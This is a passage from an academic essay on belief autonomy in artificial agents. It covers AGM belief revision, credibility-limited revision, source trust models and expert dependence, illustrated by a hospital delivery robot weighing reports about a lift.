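A porter can't pay a robot to believe that the east lift is broken, so he has to convince it. In 1995 Castelfranchi named three things that guarantee an agent's control over its beliefs: relevance, credibility and introspective competence. Roughly, the agent considers whether a message matters to its goals, whether it has good grounds to accept the message, and what it already believes and why.

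### Relevance, credibility and introspective competence

Most of the hundreds of messages the delivery robot overhears each day have nothing to do with deliveries. In *Revising Beliefs Through Arguments*, Paglieri and Castelfranchi (2005) measure the relevance of information by how many of the agent's current goals depend on it and how valuable those goals are. A change to the lunch menu affects none of the robot's goals, so the robot needn't decide whether to believe it. In *Trust in Relevance*, they point out that even true information is useless unless it bears on the recipient's needs and goals, and that relevance, like truth, is not self-evident. A notice that decorators will close corridor B on Friday seems irrelevant until the robot gets a Friday delivery there, so it is safer to store such messages than to delete them.

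Checking for relevance gives the robot little protection against a competent liar, who will lie about something relevant to it, such as the lifts. The robot then has to judge whether the report is credible. Paglieri and Castelfranchi hold that credibility depends on the information for and against the report, including how reliable the source is.

The robot has to know what it already believes before it can weigh a report against those beliefs, which is presumably why it needs introspective competence. Suppose it believes that the east lift works and a porter says that it doesn't. The robot may have seen a nurse step out of the lift a minute ago, or it may only have heard last week that the lift was fine. It should resist the porter more in the first case, but it can do so only if it knows where its belief came from.

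An agent could pass all three tests and still believe whatever one informant wanted. For example, a delivery robot with no camera might learn about lifts only from the cleaning contractor. It can check that each report concerns its deliveries and agrees with its other beliefs about lifts, and it can remember where those beliefs came from. But they all came from the contractor, so he can mislead the robot as long as his reports are consistent. This is a good reason to require independent sources and justified beliefs, as Castelfranchi did in 2012. A cheap camera would increase this robot's belief autonomy more than a better way of weighing the contractor's reports would.

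### The AGM theory of belief revision

The standard theory of how beliefs should change does not include the sources of information. Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson published the theory, called AGM after their initials, in 1985. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006), the field of belief revision grew out of computer scientists' work on updating databases and philosophers' work on rational changes of mind.

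AGM represents an agent's beliefs as a *belief set* K, which contains every sentence the agent believes and everything that logically follows from those sentences. No real agent could hold so many beliefs, so the philosopher Isaac Levi read K as what the agent is committed to believing. K can change in three ways. In expansion, written K + p, the agent adds a sentence p and gives nothing up. In contraction, K ÷ p, it stops believing p and adds nothing. In revision, K * p, it adds p and gives up whatever it must to stay consistent. Revision combines the other two operations:

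> K * p = (K ÷ ¬p) + p

The agent first gives up any belief that p is false and then adds p. The theory requires revision to satisfy six basic postulates, in which Cn(X) stands for all the logical consequences of X:

| Postulate | Condition | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Closure | K * p = Cn(K * p) | The agent believes whatever follows from its beliefs |
| Success | p ∈ K * p | The agent accepts p |
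| Inclusion | K * p ⊆ K + p | It gains only p and what follows from p and its old beliefs |
| Vacuity | If ¬p ∉ K, then K * p = K + p | If p contradicts nothing it believes, it gives nothing up |
| Consistency | If p is consistent, so is K * p | Only a self-contradictory p can make its beliefs inconsistent |
| Extensionality | If p and q are logically equivalent, K * p = K * q | The wording makes no difference |

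The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls Success the most controversial of the six. An agent that satisfies Success believes whatever anyone tells it. It has a sort of executive autonomy in believing, because it can choose how to fit a report with its other beliefs, much as the obedient robot can choose its route, but it can't reject the report. If it receives a self-contradictory report, it has to accept that too, and since everything follows from a contradiction, it will then believe every sentence in its language.

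One could defend Success by reading p as information the agent has already decided to accept, so that AGM describes only what happens after that decision. On this reading, AGM is compatible with belief autonomy but leaves out the decision that belief autonomy is about. Paglieri and Castelfranchi make a similar complaint, that AGM doesn't explain how or why an agent comes to believe some propositions rather than others.

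### Three beliefs about a lift

Suppose the robot sees that the green light above the east lift is on (g). It also believes that if the light is on, the lift works (g → e), so it believes that the lift works (e). The cleaning robot now tells it that the lift is broken (¬e).

An AGM agent has to accept this report, so it must give up e. It can't keep both g and g → e, because together they imply e. The postulates allow three results:

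| The robot gives up | Afterwards it believes |
|---|---|
| g → e | The lift is broken although the light is on |
| g | The lift is broken and the light is off |
| Both | The lift is broken, with no view about the light |

In the second result, the robot concludes that the light is off even though its camera shows that it is on. *The role of goals in belief selection* notes that Gärdenfors recognised that logic alone doesn't tell an agent which beliefs to give up. He proposed ranking beliefs by *entrenchment*, roughly how useful they are in inquiry and deliberation, and giving up the least entrenched first. An agent following this approach should generally keep a law of nature in preference to a single fact. The rule about the lift's light isn't a law of nature, but a robot that favoured general beliefs over particular ones would still keep the rule and reject what its camera shows. However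 the robot ranks its beliefs, it will conclude that the lift is broken.

### Restoring the power to refuse

The AI researcher Julia Galliers, whose work Castelfranchi cited in 1995, had already proposed agents that choose whether and how to revise their beliefs. In *Belief revision and a theory of communication* (1990), she does not assume that new evidence is true, and she measures a belief's strength by how well it persists when challenged.

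*Automating the librarian*, by Cawsey, Galliers and colleagues, describes a program that applies Galliers's theory. When it receives a report that p, it considers both p and its negation and compares the consistent sets of beliefs it could hold as a result. Keeping its present beliefs is always an option. It prefers the sets that give new support to the most core beliefs. It breaks ties by choosing the sets whose basic assumptions have the best backing, so clear perception counts for more than hearsay. If sets are still tied, it prefers those that change its present beliefs least. It fully accepts p only if every top-ranked set contains p.

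In one example, a woman goes to collect her car after another breakdown and expects a bill. The garage assistant says that as far as he knows there is nothing to pay, but he isn't certain. His word is weak evidence, and accepting it would mean changing more of her other beliefs than rejecting it would, so she still expects to pay, whereas an AGM agent would have believed him. Then the owner tells her firmly that there is nothing to pay, and she believes him.

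The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson and others later studied refusal more generally, under the name *non-prioritised revision*. *From Doyle to AGM* (2026) describes it as letting an agent accept all, part or none of new information, depending on how credible and reliable the agent judges it to be. In one form, *semi-revision*, the agent accepts a conflicting report only if it has more epistemic value than the beliefs it contradicts.

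Semi-revision is easiest to carry out on a *belief base*, which contains only the beliefs the agent holds independently, not those that merely follow from them. The robot's base is {g, g → e}. The robot adds the report ¬e, finds that the three sentences can't all be true, and gives up at least one of them. It may give up the report, which has no priority over the old beliefs.

*Credibility-limited revision*, which Hansson and three colleagues developed in 2001, makes the decision first. The agent has a set C of credible sentences, and its new beliefs K ? p are:

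> K ? p = K * p if p ∈ C
>
> K ? p = K if p ∉ C

The agent either accepts the report or leaves its beliefs unchanged. *On Limited Non-Prioritised Belief Revision Operators with Dynamic Scope* (2021) calls this property relative success. *Credibility-Limited Revision for Epistemic Spaces* (2024) proves that AGM revision is the special case of credibility-limited revision in which everything counts as credible.

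Suppose our robot counts a sentence as credible if it could be true while the green light is on. We can compare its response to two messages with an AGM robot's:

| Message | AGM revision | Credibility-limited revision |
|---|---|---|
| The lift is broken (¬e) | Accepts it and gives up g, the rule or both | Accepts it, keeps g and gives up the rule |
| The light is off (¬g) | Accepts it | Refuses it and changes nothing |

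The first row depends on an extra condition. Without it, the robot could accept the credible report that the lift is broken by giving up its belief that the light is on. The cleaning robot would then have made it doubt its camera through a credible report about something else. *System of Spheres-based Two Level Credibility-limited Revisions* (2023) discusses a condition that prevents this: if a sentence is not credible, the agent must still believe its negation after revising by any credible sentence. "The light is off" is not credible, so the robot must keep believing that the light is on and give up the rule instead.

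The same paper also describes a middle grade of credibility, where the agent doesn't accept a report but stops believing the opposite. The robot would then have no view on whether the lift works, which is sensible if it can go and look. An agent can also accept part of a report. If the porter says that both lifts are broken and the robot can see the west lift moving, it might believe him only about the east one. *Selective Credibility-Limited Belief Update* (Aravanis, 2026) applies this idea to news that the world has changed. In one version, the agent accepts the most informative part that it finds credible.

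Credibility-limited revision has a gap as a model of belief autonomy, because C contains sentences but no information about who sent them. The robot has to treat "the east lift is broken" the same way whether the lift engineer or the cleaning robot says it. We could let the robot redraw C for each message, but then the procedure for redrawing C would determine which messages the robot believes, and the model doesn't describe that procedure. Galliers's model is older but closer to what Castelfranchi needs, since the woman at the garage believes the owner and not the assistant.

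### Storing a report without believing it

Paglieri and Castelfranchi's own model, data-oriented belief revision, starts from the distinction between stored data and accepted beliefs that Paglieri also uses to model wishful thinking. The agent believes a datum if and only if

> f(c, i, l) > k

Here c is the datum's credibility, l is its likeability, and i is its importance, which measures how many other data the agent would have to revise if it revised this one. The function f and the threshold k vary from one agent to another.

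When the cleaning robot sends its report, the delivery robot stores the content, who sent it and how reliable the sender is. Leaving aside how it should arrive at that last figure, Paglieri and Castelfranchi give an example of how it could calculate credibility:

> c = [1 − (1 − s₁)(1 − s₂)…] × (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)…

The s terms are the credibilities of the data that support the report, and the a terms are the credibilities of the data against it. Suppose the robot believes anything with a credibility above 0.5 and gives the cleaning robot a reliability of 0.6. The green light and the rule about it together have a credibility of 0.5 as evidence against the report. The report's credibility is then 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, so the robot doesn't believe it.

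An hour later, an engineer mentions that the light is stuck on, and the light's credibility as evidence falls to 0.1. The old report now has a credibility of 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54, so the robot believes that the lift is broken, although nobody has repeated the report. A robot that used only credibility-limited revision would have discarded the report when it refused it, so it would have nothing to reconsider.

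Data can also conflict without harm. The robot can store one report that the lift works and another that it doesn't, and use each to judge the other. Paglieri and Castelfranchi compare this with goals, where an agent may have contradictory desires but has to resolve the contradiction before it forms intentions.

The formula also shows why Castelfranchi wants an agent's sources to be independent. If two porters, each with a reliability of 0.6, say that the lift is broken and nothing counts against them, the report's credibility is 1 − 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.84. But if both are repeating what the cleaning robot told them, they should convince the agent no more than one porter would. The formula still gives 0.84 unless the agent has traced both reports to the cleaning robot.

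### Keeping reasons or keeping consistent

Philosophers distinguish two views of how an agent should revise its beliefs. On the foundations view, it should remember its reasons for each belief and give up the belief when those reasons fail. On the coherence view, it doesn't need to remember its reasons, and should change its beliefs only as much as it must to keep them consistent and well connected.

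An example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows what a record of reasons adds. Abe and Bob both believe the Liberal Party will support a steel subsidy and that Ms Smith, a Liberal MP, will vote for it. Abe holds the two beliefs independently, while Bob believes she will vote for it if and only if the party supports it. When they learn that the party won't support the subsidy, Abe still expects her to vote for it and Bob doesn't. Their belief sets were the same beforehand, so in AGM the difference has to come from different rules for selecting which beliefs to keep.

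According to the encyclopedia, it is a mistake to equate belief bases with the foundations view and belief sets with the coherence view. A belief set is full of trivial consequences, such as "either Paris or Rome is the capital of France", which no coherentist thinks help to justify anything. The example still shows that two agents can believe the same things for different reasons, and that the reasons affect what they should believe next.

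Introspective competence needs the foundations view, at least if it includes knowing why one believes something. Suppose the delivery robot discovers that the cleaning robot has been lying to it all week. It now has to find every belief that came from the cleaning robot and everything it inferred from those beliefs. It can do this if it has recorded its reasons. If it has only kept its beliefs consistent, it will keep any lie that fits with its other beliefs, as a careful liar's lies would. *Belief Revision*, a paper on the philosopher John Pollock's website, goes further and argues that any proper account of belief revision needs the arguments that support an agent's beliefs.

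AGM can't even represent an agent that knows *what* it believes. The belief set K can contain "the lift works", but it can't contain "I don't believe that the lift works", because AGM has no way to express that sentence within K. The logician Krister Segerberg's dynamic doxastic logic adds an operator B for belief, so that B¬Bp means that the agent believes that it doesn't believe p. The agent would still need a record of reasons, because the operator doesn't show why it believes anything.

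Keeping track of every reason for a belief takes a lot of work, and people don't do it. Most of us, for example, have forgotten where we learned that Canberra is the capital of Australia. As a compromise, the program that Cawsey and colleagues describe keeps a belief that has lost all its justifications until something challenges the belief itself. Galliers accordingly calls her model a blend of the coherence and foundations views in *Autonomous belief revision and communication*. This saves a lot of checking, but an agent could keep the conclusions it drew from a lie after it stopped trusting the liar. To protect belief autonomy, it might be better to record reasons at least for what other agents have said, since those are the beliefs that others can plant.

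### Can an agent refuse every correction?

An agent that can refuse reports might refuse all the ones it most needs. The formal conditions in *On Limited Non-Prioritised Belief Revision Operators with Dynamic Scope* allow the set of sentences an agent finds credible to be so small that it contains only those compatible with what the agent already believes. Such an agent can learn new things but can never find out that it was wrong. For example, a robot of this kind that wrongly believes the east lift works will reject the engineer's report, the out-of-order sign and the evidence of its own camera. It could keep waiting for the lift even though its beliefs are consistent.

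One reply is that such a robot doesn't really have beliefs. The philosopher Grace Helton holds that a mental state counts as a belief only if the agent is capable of revising it in response to evidence. On this view, the robot's state only resembles a belief that the lift works. This may be right about what beliefs are, but it doesn't help the robot deliver the saline to ward 6. The view also requires only the capacity to revise, which an agent might hardly ever use. Helton accepts this because people often fail to revise their beliefs when they meet conflicting evidence.

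Castelfranchi's demand that beliefs be justified gives him a better reply. In deciding what to believe about the lift, the stubborn robot ignores the evidence as completely as the credulous AGM robot does, so neither has belief autonomy. The stubborn robot's refusals, like the contrarian's, look independent but aren't based on reasons. A fairer test of belief autonomy is whether enough independent evidence would change the agent's mind.

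Paglieri and Castelfranchi show how far agents can differ and still pass this test. They model two people from the Gospels, Mary Magdalene, who quickly believed in the resurrection, and St Thomas, who wanted to touch the wounds first. Mary gives an unknown source a reliability of 0.7 and has a threshold of 0.6, while Thomas's values are 0.3 and 0.8. If nothing counts against a report, one stranger is enough to convince Mary. Thomas would need five independent strangers, because by the formula above four would bring him only to 1 − 0.7⁴ ≈ 0.76, and five to 0.83.

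However, if anything that counts against a report has a credibility of exactly 1, the formula gives the report a credibility of 0, however many witnesses support it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar problem for agents that update probabilities by Bayes' rule, which can never come to believe something they have given a probability of 0. Starting with a tiny probability instead of 0 helps only once, because the agent becomes certain of whatever it accepts and can't later accept the opposite. A designer who wants a correctable robot should therefore keep it from becoming completely certain about things like lifts, even after it has accepted a report about them.

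Paglieri and Castelfranchi read Thomas's story as a case of *global persuasion*, in which Jesus wants Thomas to become more trusting in general as well as to believe in one miracle. Anyone who can lower an agent's threshold for belief can change many of its beliefs without offering evidence for any of them, so an agent that controls its beliefs has to control its standards too. It shouldn't refuse all advice about those standards, because some of it is good, such as a warning that it ignores evidence against what it already thinks. But if the delivery robot relaxes its standards whenever someone calls it too suspicious, the cleaning robot will soon learn to influence its beliefs by making that accusation.

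## How an agent judges its sources

Paglieri and Castelfranchi's calculations start from a figure for each source's credibility, which is how competent and sincere an agent thinks the source is on a given matter. The delivery robot gave the cleaning robot 0.6. If it had chosen 0.5, it would not have believed the report about the lift even after the engineer told it that the light was stuck on.

### Competence and sincerity

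A porter looks at the wrong lift and sincerely but mistakenly reports that the east lift is broken. The cleaning robot has just used the east lift and knows it works, but sends the same report because it wants the lift to itself. The delivery robot should treat the two reports differently, because the porter might correct the mistake if asked to look again, while the cleaning robot would repeat the lie.

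Castelfranchi and Falcone's general theory of trust covers both faults. In "Principles of Trust for MAS" (1998), they analyse X's trust in Y as a set of beliefs about a goal X has. X believes that Y is able to do something that would achieve the goal, that Y is willing and will actually do it, and that relying on Y is necessary or at least better than not doing so. When the goal is to find something out, X wants a true report from Y, so Y's ability is mostly competence and Y's willingness is mostly sincerity. In a simple numerical version, X multiplies its degrees of certainty on these points, so a source can't make up for dishonesty by being well informed. If the delivery robot is 0.9 certain that the cleaning robot knows about the lift but only 0.3 certain that it will tell the truth, its trust is 0.27.

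According to Falcone, Sapienza and Castelfranchi (2015), in *The Relevance of Categories for Trusting Information Sources*, trust of this kind depends on the kind of information the agent wants. The robot may trust the lift engineer completely about lifts and hardly at all about how much saline ward 6 has left. A source's sincerity also varies with the subject, because its motives do. The cleaning robot gains by lying about lifts but not about a wet floor. In da Costa Pereira, Tettamanzi and Villata's *A Belief-Based Approach to Measuring Message Acceptability*, whether an agent accepts a message therefore depends partly on what it believes about the source's goals.

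The robot often has to judge people it has never met, and it can use their category to do so. If it has learned that engineers know about lifts, it can trust a new engineer on her first day. In *From Manifesta to Krypta*, Falcone, Piunti and colleagues distinguish *manifesta*, which are observable signs such as an engineer's uniform, from *krypta*, the hidden qualities those signs indicate, such as her knowledge of lifts. In their simulations, inferring krypta from manifesta helped agents choose which strangers to rely on. This works only while the signs are hard to fake, so it can fail if someone who isn't an engineer borrows a uniform.

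### Trusting the source but not the message

An agent can trust a source and still have good reason to doubt a message. In *Information sources*, Castelfranchi, Falcone and Sapienza make the strength of a belief depend on how competent and reliable the agent thinks the source is, how certain the source is, and how sure the agent is that the message came from that source. Suppose the robot receives a message with the engineer's name on it, saying that the east lift is broken. Even if the robot trusts her completely, it has reason to doubt the message if she wrote "I think it's broken", or if the cleaning robot may have sent it in her name.

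An agent can also believe a report without trusting its source any more than before. If the cleaning robot, which wants the east lift for itself, reports that the lift is working, the delivery robot can believe the report because the cleaning robot had a motive to say the opposite.

Someone who wants to discredit a message can attack any of the grounds for trusting its source. Castelfranchi and Sapienza (2014), in *Who to believe?*, trace these grounds to personal experience, reputation and reasoning, and describe moves against each. The cleaning robot can remind the delivery robot of a day when the engineer was wrong, report that the porters think badly of her, or point out that her firm earns money from repairs. Such attacks could lead the delivery robot to ignore the engineer, the only person who knows whether the lift works, even though they don't bear directly on that question.

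### When two reports are worth only one

Independent sources matter to Castelfranchi's account of belief autonomy, and Bayes' rule shows how much they are worth. Suppose the robot thinks there is a 0.2 probability that the east lift is broken. A porter who has looked at it will say it is broken with probability 0.8 if it is, and 0.2 if it isn't. His report is four times as likely if it is true, so it multiplies the odds by four:

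> before any report: 0.2 / 0.8 = 1/4, a probability of 0.2
>
> after one report: 1/4 × 4 = 1, a probability of 0.5
>
> after a second, independent report: 1 × 4 = 4, a probability of 0.8

If the second porter is only repeating what the first told him, the robot should keep its probability that the lift is broken at 0.5. He would have said the same thing whether or not the lift was broken, so his report doesn't change the odds. In an intermediate case, the second porter checks for himself half the time and otherwise repeats what he has heard. He will then agree with the first porter's report with probability 0.9 if the lift is broken and 0.6 if it isn't, so his agreement multiplies the odds by 1.5 and raises the probability to 0.6.

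Two porters' reports are independent in the sense needed here if learning one tells us nothing more about the other once we know whether the lift is broken. Reports from porters who have never spoken to each other may still not be independent. If both porters rely on the same faulty indicator light, they will be wrong together. The robot therefore has to ask its sources how they know, and remember the answers. Huynh (2006), in *Trust and Reputation in Open Multi-Agent Systems*, lists correlated evidence among the problems that any model of trust between agents has to face.

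### Choosing whom to rely on

Suzanne Barber and Jisun Park, computer scientists at the University of Texas at Austin, took up Castelfranchi's idea that an autonomous agent must control its beliefs as well as its goals. In *Agent belief autonomy in open multi-agent systems* (2004), they define an agent's degree of belief autonomy by how much it depends on others to form its beliefs about the world. They propose that an agent choose its sources by trustworthiness, coverage and cost. An agent knows only some of the available sources, so it also has to rely on others to describe the sources they know.

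Park and Barber's *Information Quality Assurance by Lazy Exploration of Information Source Combinations Space* turns these criteria into formulas. Cost is the number of links a report crosses to reach the agent. If a source passes on what it heard from a second source, which heard it from a third, the cost is three units. The agent sees only this total, not who the original source was.

Coverage measures how much of what the agent needs to know a source can supply. Suppose the robot counts delivering saline as twice as important as delivering linen. To deliver saline it needs to know about stocks and lifts, and to deliver linen it needs to know about lifts and the laundry's hours. Park and Barber's method divides each goal's weight equally among the items it requires:

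| Item | From saline (weight 2) | From linen (weight 1) | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stocks | 1 | – | 1 |
| Lifts | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Laundry hours | – | 0.5 | 0.5 |

An engineer who knows only about lifts covers 60% of what the robot needs for the saline (1.5/2.5) and 75% of what it needs for the linen (1.5/2).

The agent has to choose a combination of sources, which is difficult because the number of combinations grows very quickly. With three items and two sources for each, the agent can use either source or both for every item, which gives 3³ = 27 combinations. With ten items and five sources for each, there are more than 800 trillion. Park and Barber's solution is a *lazy* search. At each step, the agent considers only its present combination and those that add or remove one source for one item, and chooses the one with the highest total trustworthiness.

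Park and Barber tested this on simulated drones that tracked moving targets and shared the targets' locations. All the drones made errors, some larger than others. Park and Barber ran the lazy search and an exhaustive search for 100 steps each, with up to 20 drones. The lazy search lost very little accuracy, and its computing time grew almost linearly, while that of the exhaustive search grew exponentially. In a related experiment, *Robust partner selection scheme for information quality assurance despite uncertainty* (Barber and Park, 2004) found that agents that kept adapting whom they depended on could form an efficient, well-informed network.

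These results are good on speed but less helpful on independence, because Park and Barber score a combination by averaging the trustworthiness of each item's sources. Adding a second porter who is slightly less trustworthy than the first lowers the average, even though he might catch the first porter's mistakes. In the Bayesian example, a second independent porter raised the probability from 0.5 to 0.8, and he would have been nearly as useful if he had been a little less reliable. An agent that maximises average trustworthiness tends to rely on one favourite source for each item.

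The drones also had no reason to deceive each other. Park's dissertation, *From partner selection to collaboration in information sharing multi-agent systems*, goes on to consider competitive settings, where a self-interested agent both asks for and provides information. It uses game theory to find the agent's best strategy for doing both.

### Learning whom to trust

The simplest way to estimate a source's reliability is to count how often it has been right. One common rule is (times right + 1) / (times checked + 2). A new source starts at 1/2, and one that was right in eight of ten checks gets 9/12 = 0.75. The added numbers stop the agent from becoming certain about a source after one or two reports.

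Counting takes time, and in an open system, where agents come and go, the robot may never deal with the same source twice. Huynh's model, FIRE, therefore combines direct experience with three other kinds of evidence: the source's role, reports from witnesses, and references that the source itself supplies. Witnesses and referees can also be wrong or dishonest, so the robot has to judge them too, and Huynh adds a second model to estimate their credibility.

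Often the robot can't check a report soon, or at all, but it can still learn something about the sender from how plausible the message is. In *Trusting the messenger because of the message*, Paglieri and colleagues (2014) model how the quality of a message affects the agent's trust in its source. The agent divides the credit or blame between the source's competence and sincerity. If a porter with no interest in the lifts makes an absurd claim about them, the robot should probably doubt his knowledge, but if the cleaning robot makes the same claim, the robot should probably doubt the cleaning robot's honesty.

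The philosophers Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann have a simple model that puts numbers on the feedback. A reliable source always reports the truth, and an unreliable one in effect tosses a coin. Suppose the robot thinks that a porter is reliable with probability 0.6. He will then say that the lift is broken with probability 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8 if it is, and 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 if it isn't, which makes him the porter of the earlier example. We can now follow the robot's trust in him as well as its belief about the lift:

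| What the robot has heard | The lift is broken | The first porter is reliable |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| The first porter says it is broken | 0.5 | 0.375 |
| A second, independent porter agrees | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| The second porter only repeats the first | 0.5 | 0.375 |

The porter's first report surprises the robot, so it becomes more confident that his claim is true but trusts him less as a source. Its trust in him is restored if an independent source agrees, but not if another report merely repeats what he said.

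People seem to reason in roughly this way. In *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content*, Collins, Hahn and colleagues (2018) gave participants expected and unexpected claims from more and less reliable sources. Participants revised their view of a source, without prompting, according to how expected its claim was, and gave more weight to claims from sources they considered reliable. *Disinformation elicits learning biases* similarly reports that, in a repeated choice task, feedback had more effect on people's next choice when it came from a more credible source.

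### The circle between trust and belief

The robot uses its trust in the porter to judge his message, and then uses the message to judge the porter, so it could count the same evidence twice. If it first lowered the porter's reliability to 0.375 and then used that figure to judge the same message, it would put the probability that the lift is broken at about 0.35 instead of 0.5. To avoid this, the robot should update the reliability and the probability together from their old values, as in the table, and apply the lower reliability only to what the porter says next.

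A more serious problem is that the robot may start with a false belief. Suppose it is 98% sure that the lift works, perhaps because the cleaning robot has said so all week, but the lift is broken. When the porter reports this, the robot raises its probability that the lift is broken only from 0.02 to about 0.08, while its estimate of his reliability falls from 0.6 to about 0.06. The robot has applied Bayes' rule correctly, yet it now distrusts the porter for telling the truth. A liar who reaches the robot early can therefore protect the lie, because the robot will lose trust in anyone who honestly contradicts it.

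Park and Barber's method has the same weakness. They would like to score a source by how far its reports are from the truth, but the agent doesn't know the truth, so it measures how far they are from its own belief. Suppose the cleaning contractor tells the robot that ward 6 has 30 bags of saline, a nurse says 10, and the nurse is right. If the robot averages the two reports and gives the contractor's a weight of 80%, it will believe there are 26 bags. The contractor then appears to be wrong by 4 and the nurse by 16, mainly because the robot already trusted the contractor more, and as a result it trusts him even more next time.

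Park and Barber limit the damage by giving a disagreement less weight when either the agent's belief or the source's report was uncertain. This helps a robot that knows it is unsure, but not one that is confidently wrong. Paglieri and colleagues make the feedback depend on social comparison and on how much a message reduces the agent's uncertainty. If social comparison includes checking a source against others, it could help as the second porter did, provided those others are independent. The surest protection is to check some answers without relying on any of the sources being judged. If the robot counts the bags on ward 6 once a week, it will soon notice that the nurse is usually right.

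The circle can also divide a group. In a model by Erik Olsson and Staffan Angere, a source can be *anti-reliable*, meaning that its claims are evidence for the opposite. Collins and colleagues note that simulated societies built on this model typically polarise. Once two groups disagree, each finds the other's claims implausible and begins to distrust the people making them. Eventually each group takes the other's reports as evidence for its own view, and further discussion increases the disagreement.

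### Does relying on experts reduce belief autonomy?

On Barber and Park's definition, a robot that asks an engineer about a lift has less belief autonomy than one that looks with its own camera, because the first robot depends on the engineer for some of its beliefs about the world.

Their later paper gives a formula for dependence. If we call one item of information from one source a report, the formula is:

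> dependence = sources used × reports used / reports available

Suppose the contractor, the nurse and the engineer can each tell the robot about lifts, stocks and corridors, so that nine reports are available. A robot that asks only the contractor about all three topics has a dependence of 1 × 3/9 ≈ 0.33. One that asks everybody about everything has a dependence of 3 × 9/9 = 3, nine times as much. Yet the contractor could mislead the first robot undetected, while the second would notice that the others contradicted him. The formula works well for arranging combinations in Park and Barber's search, but as a measure of lost autonomy it ranks these two robots in the wrong order.

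A better measure would be based on how concentrated the dependence is. Cardiff University's *Depending on others for knowledge* makes this point about networks of people. In a star network, everyone gets their information from one central source and so depends on its goodwill. The broader and more independent our sources are, the less we depend on any one of them and the more opportunity we have for intellectual autonomy.

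But even this improved measure treats relying on others as something an autonomous agent should minimise, and there are good reasons to doubt that. In "Testimony and Epistemic Autonomy" (2006), the philosopher Elizabeth Fricker describes an ideal knower who takes nobody's word for anything, and points out that a human who tried to live this way would know very little. John Hardwig's "Epistemic Dependence" (1985) went further, arguing that it is sometimes more rational to defer to experts than to think for oneself. A delivery robot that inspected the lift's motor before believing the engineer would probably reach the wrong conclusion, and would deliver the saline late.

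Alternatively, autonomy could lie in controlling whom one relies on. Linda Zagzebski defends a view of this kind in *Epistemic Authority* (2012). If I conscientiously judge that I am more likely to reach the truth by believing an expert than by working it out myself, I can let the expert's view replace my own reasoning, and my own judgement is my reason for doing so. Castelfranchi's account is closer to this view than to the dependence measure, because he asks whether an agent bases its beliefs on its own assessment of evidence and sources.

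Someone who needs an expert is often badly placed to choose one. Douven and Kriegeskorte (2026) explain in *The Emergent Basis of Expert Trust* that Alvin Goldman suggested novices look at experts' track records, arguments and agreement with one another, but admitted that this requires background knowledge novices may not have. Those who lack it might have to trust blindly. Tyler Burge and Richard Foley think this is less of a problem than it sounds, because we are entitled to accept what people tell us unless we have a reason to doubt it.

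Such an entitlement is compatible with belief autonomy only if the agent would notice a reason for doubt when there was one. A robot can normally take the engineer's word about lifts and keep its belief autonomy, as long as seeing people walk out of the lift would make it reconsider. If it believed everyone by default and never looked for reasons to doubt them, it would be as credulous as the AGM robot.

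Douven and Kriegeskorte show that agents can come to rely on good judges without reasoning about anyone's record. They took the judgements of 376 people on 1,200 general knowledge claims, half of them true, and made each person into a simulated agent. In each round, every agent takes a random claim and chooses whom to consult by drawing a name from its own urn, which starts with one ball for each agent. Once the truth is revealed, the agent adds a ball with the informant's name if the informant's judgement was better, and otherwise adds one with its own. After 1,000 rounds of a typical run, how often others consulted an agent correlated at about 0.81 with how many claims that agent judged correctly overall. Agents found the better judges faster when they shared reputations by pooling their urns.

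Douven and Kriegeskorte also report that consultation made the agents more accurate, but this is weaker evidence. In their simulation, an agent gets credit for the better of the two judgements once the truth is known, so even a badly chosen informant could never lower its score. The correlation isn't open to this objection, but it does depend on agents learning the truth after every round. This breaks the circle between trust and belief, but the robot can rarely check its beliefs this way.

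Douven and Kriegeskorte rightly call the trust in their model earned, but it is less clear whether the agents control whom they rely on. Balls never leave an urn, so an informant who was excellent for 1,000 rounds and then began to lie would remain a favourite for a long time. Each agent also has a single urn for all subjects, so an informant who did well on sport would gain influence over the agent's beliefs about science. Douven and Kriegeskorte suggest letting agents remove the names of informants who keep doing worse than the agents themselves, which would give agents some power to withdraw their trust.

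That power matters more to belief autonomy than how much an agent takes on trust. But an agent can use that power only if it has a way to find out that an expert is wrong and another source to consult when she is.

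## What one kind of autonomy is worth without the other

A person can be very careful about which experts to trust and still do whatever the boss says. Someone else may take orders from nobody and believe everything they read. Belief autonomy and goal autonomy can therefore come apart, which gives four combinations:

| | Has goals of its own | Takes its goals from others |
|---|---|---|
| Controls its beliefs | A doctor who checks what drug companies tell her and chooses her own cases | An investigator who forms her own view of a case and then obeys orders about it |
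| Doesn't control its beliefs | A trader who serves only her own goals but gets all her news from a service that a rival runs | A robot that believes every message and carries out every order |

The trader and the investigator are the useful cases, because each has one kind of autonomy and lacks the other.

### The trader and the investigator

The trader wants to make money from copper and would never buy or sell just because her rival wanted her to, so she easily meets Castelfranchi's definition of goal autonomy. But if the rival wants her to sell, his news service can report that a huge new mine is about to open. She will then sell because she expects the price to fall.

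Her goals still limit what he can get her to do. He can get her to buy, sell or wait, because for each of these there is some news that would make it the right choice, but he can't get her to give him her copper, because no news about the market would make that profitable. He controls her choice among the actions that would serve her goals on some view of the market, and these make up most of a trader's day.

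The investigator weighs the evidence and concludes that Smith is innocent. Her superintendent orders her to arrest Smith, and she does. Her independent judgement didn't help Smith, but it would have if the superintendent had told her to arrest whoever committed the crime, because she would then have used her own beliefs to decide whom to arrest. Belief autonomy gives an obedient agent influence only where its orders leave a question of fact for it to answer. A superintendent who dislikes her answers can remove that influence by naming the suspect himself.

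Unlike the trader, the investigator knows what is going on. If she also wants to keep innocent people out of prison, this knowledge gives her a reason to object, but having that goal means she has some goal autonomy. If she only wants to obey, the knowledge is of no use to her, though it may be useful to a court that later asks what she thought.

The trader may seem better off because someone could expose the rival's lies. But the rival doesn't need to lie.

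### How a judge convicts 60 people when 30 are guilty

In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) work out how far one person can steer another by choosing what evidence she sees. The person being steered is rational, her goals are fixed, and nobody lies to her. In their main example, she is a judge who must convict or acquit each defendant. She gets a utility of 1 for a just verdict and 0 for an unjust one. The prosecutor gets 1 for every conviction, just or unjust. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty.

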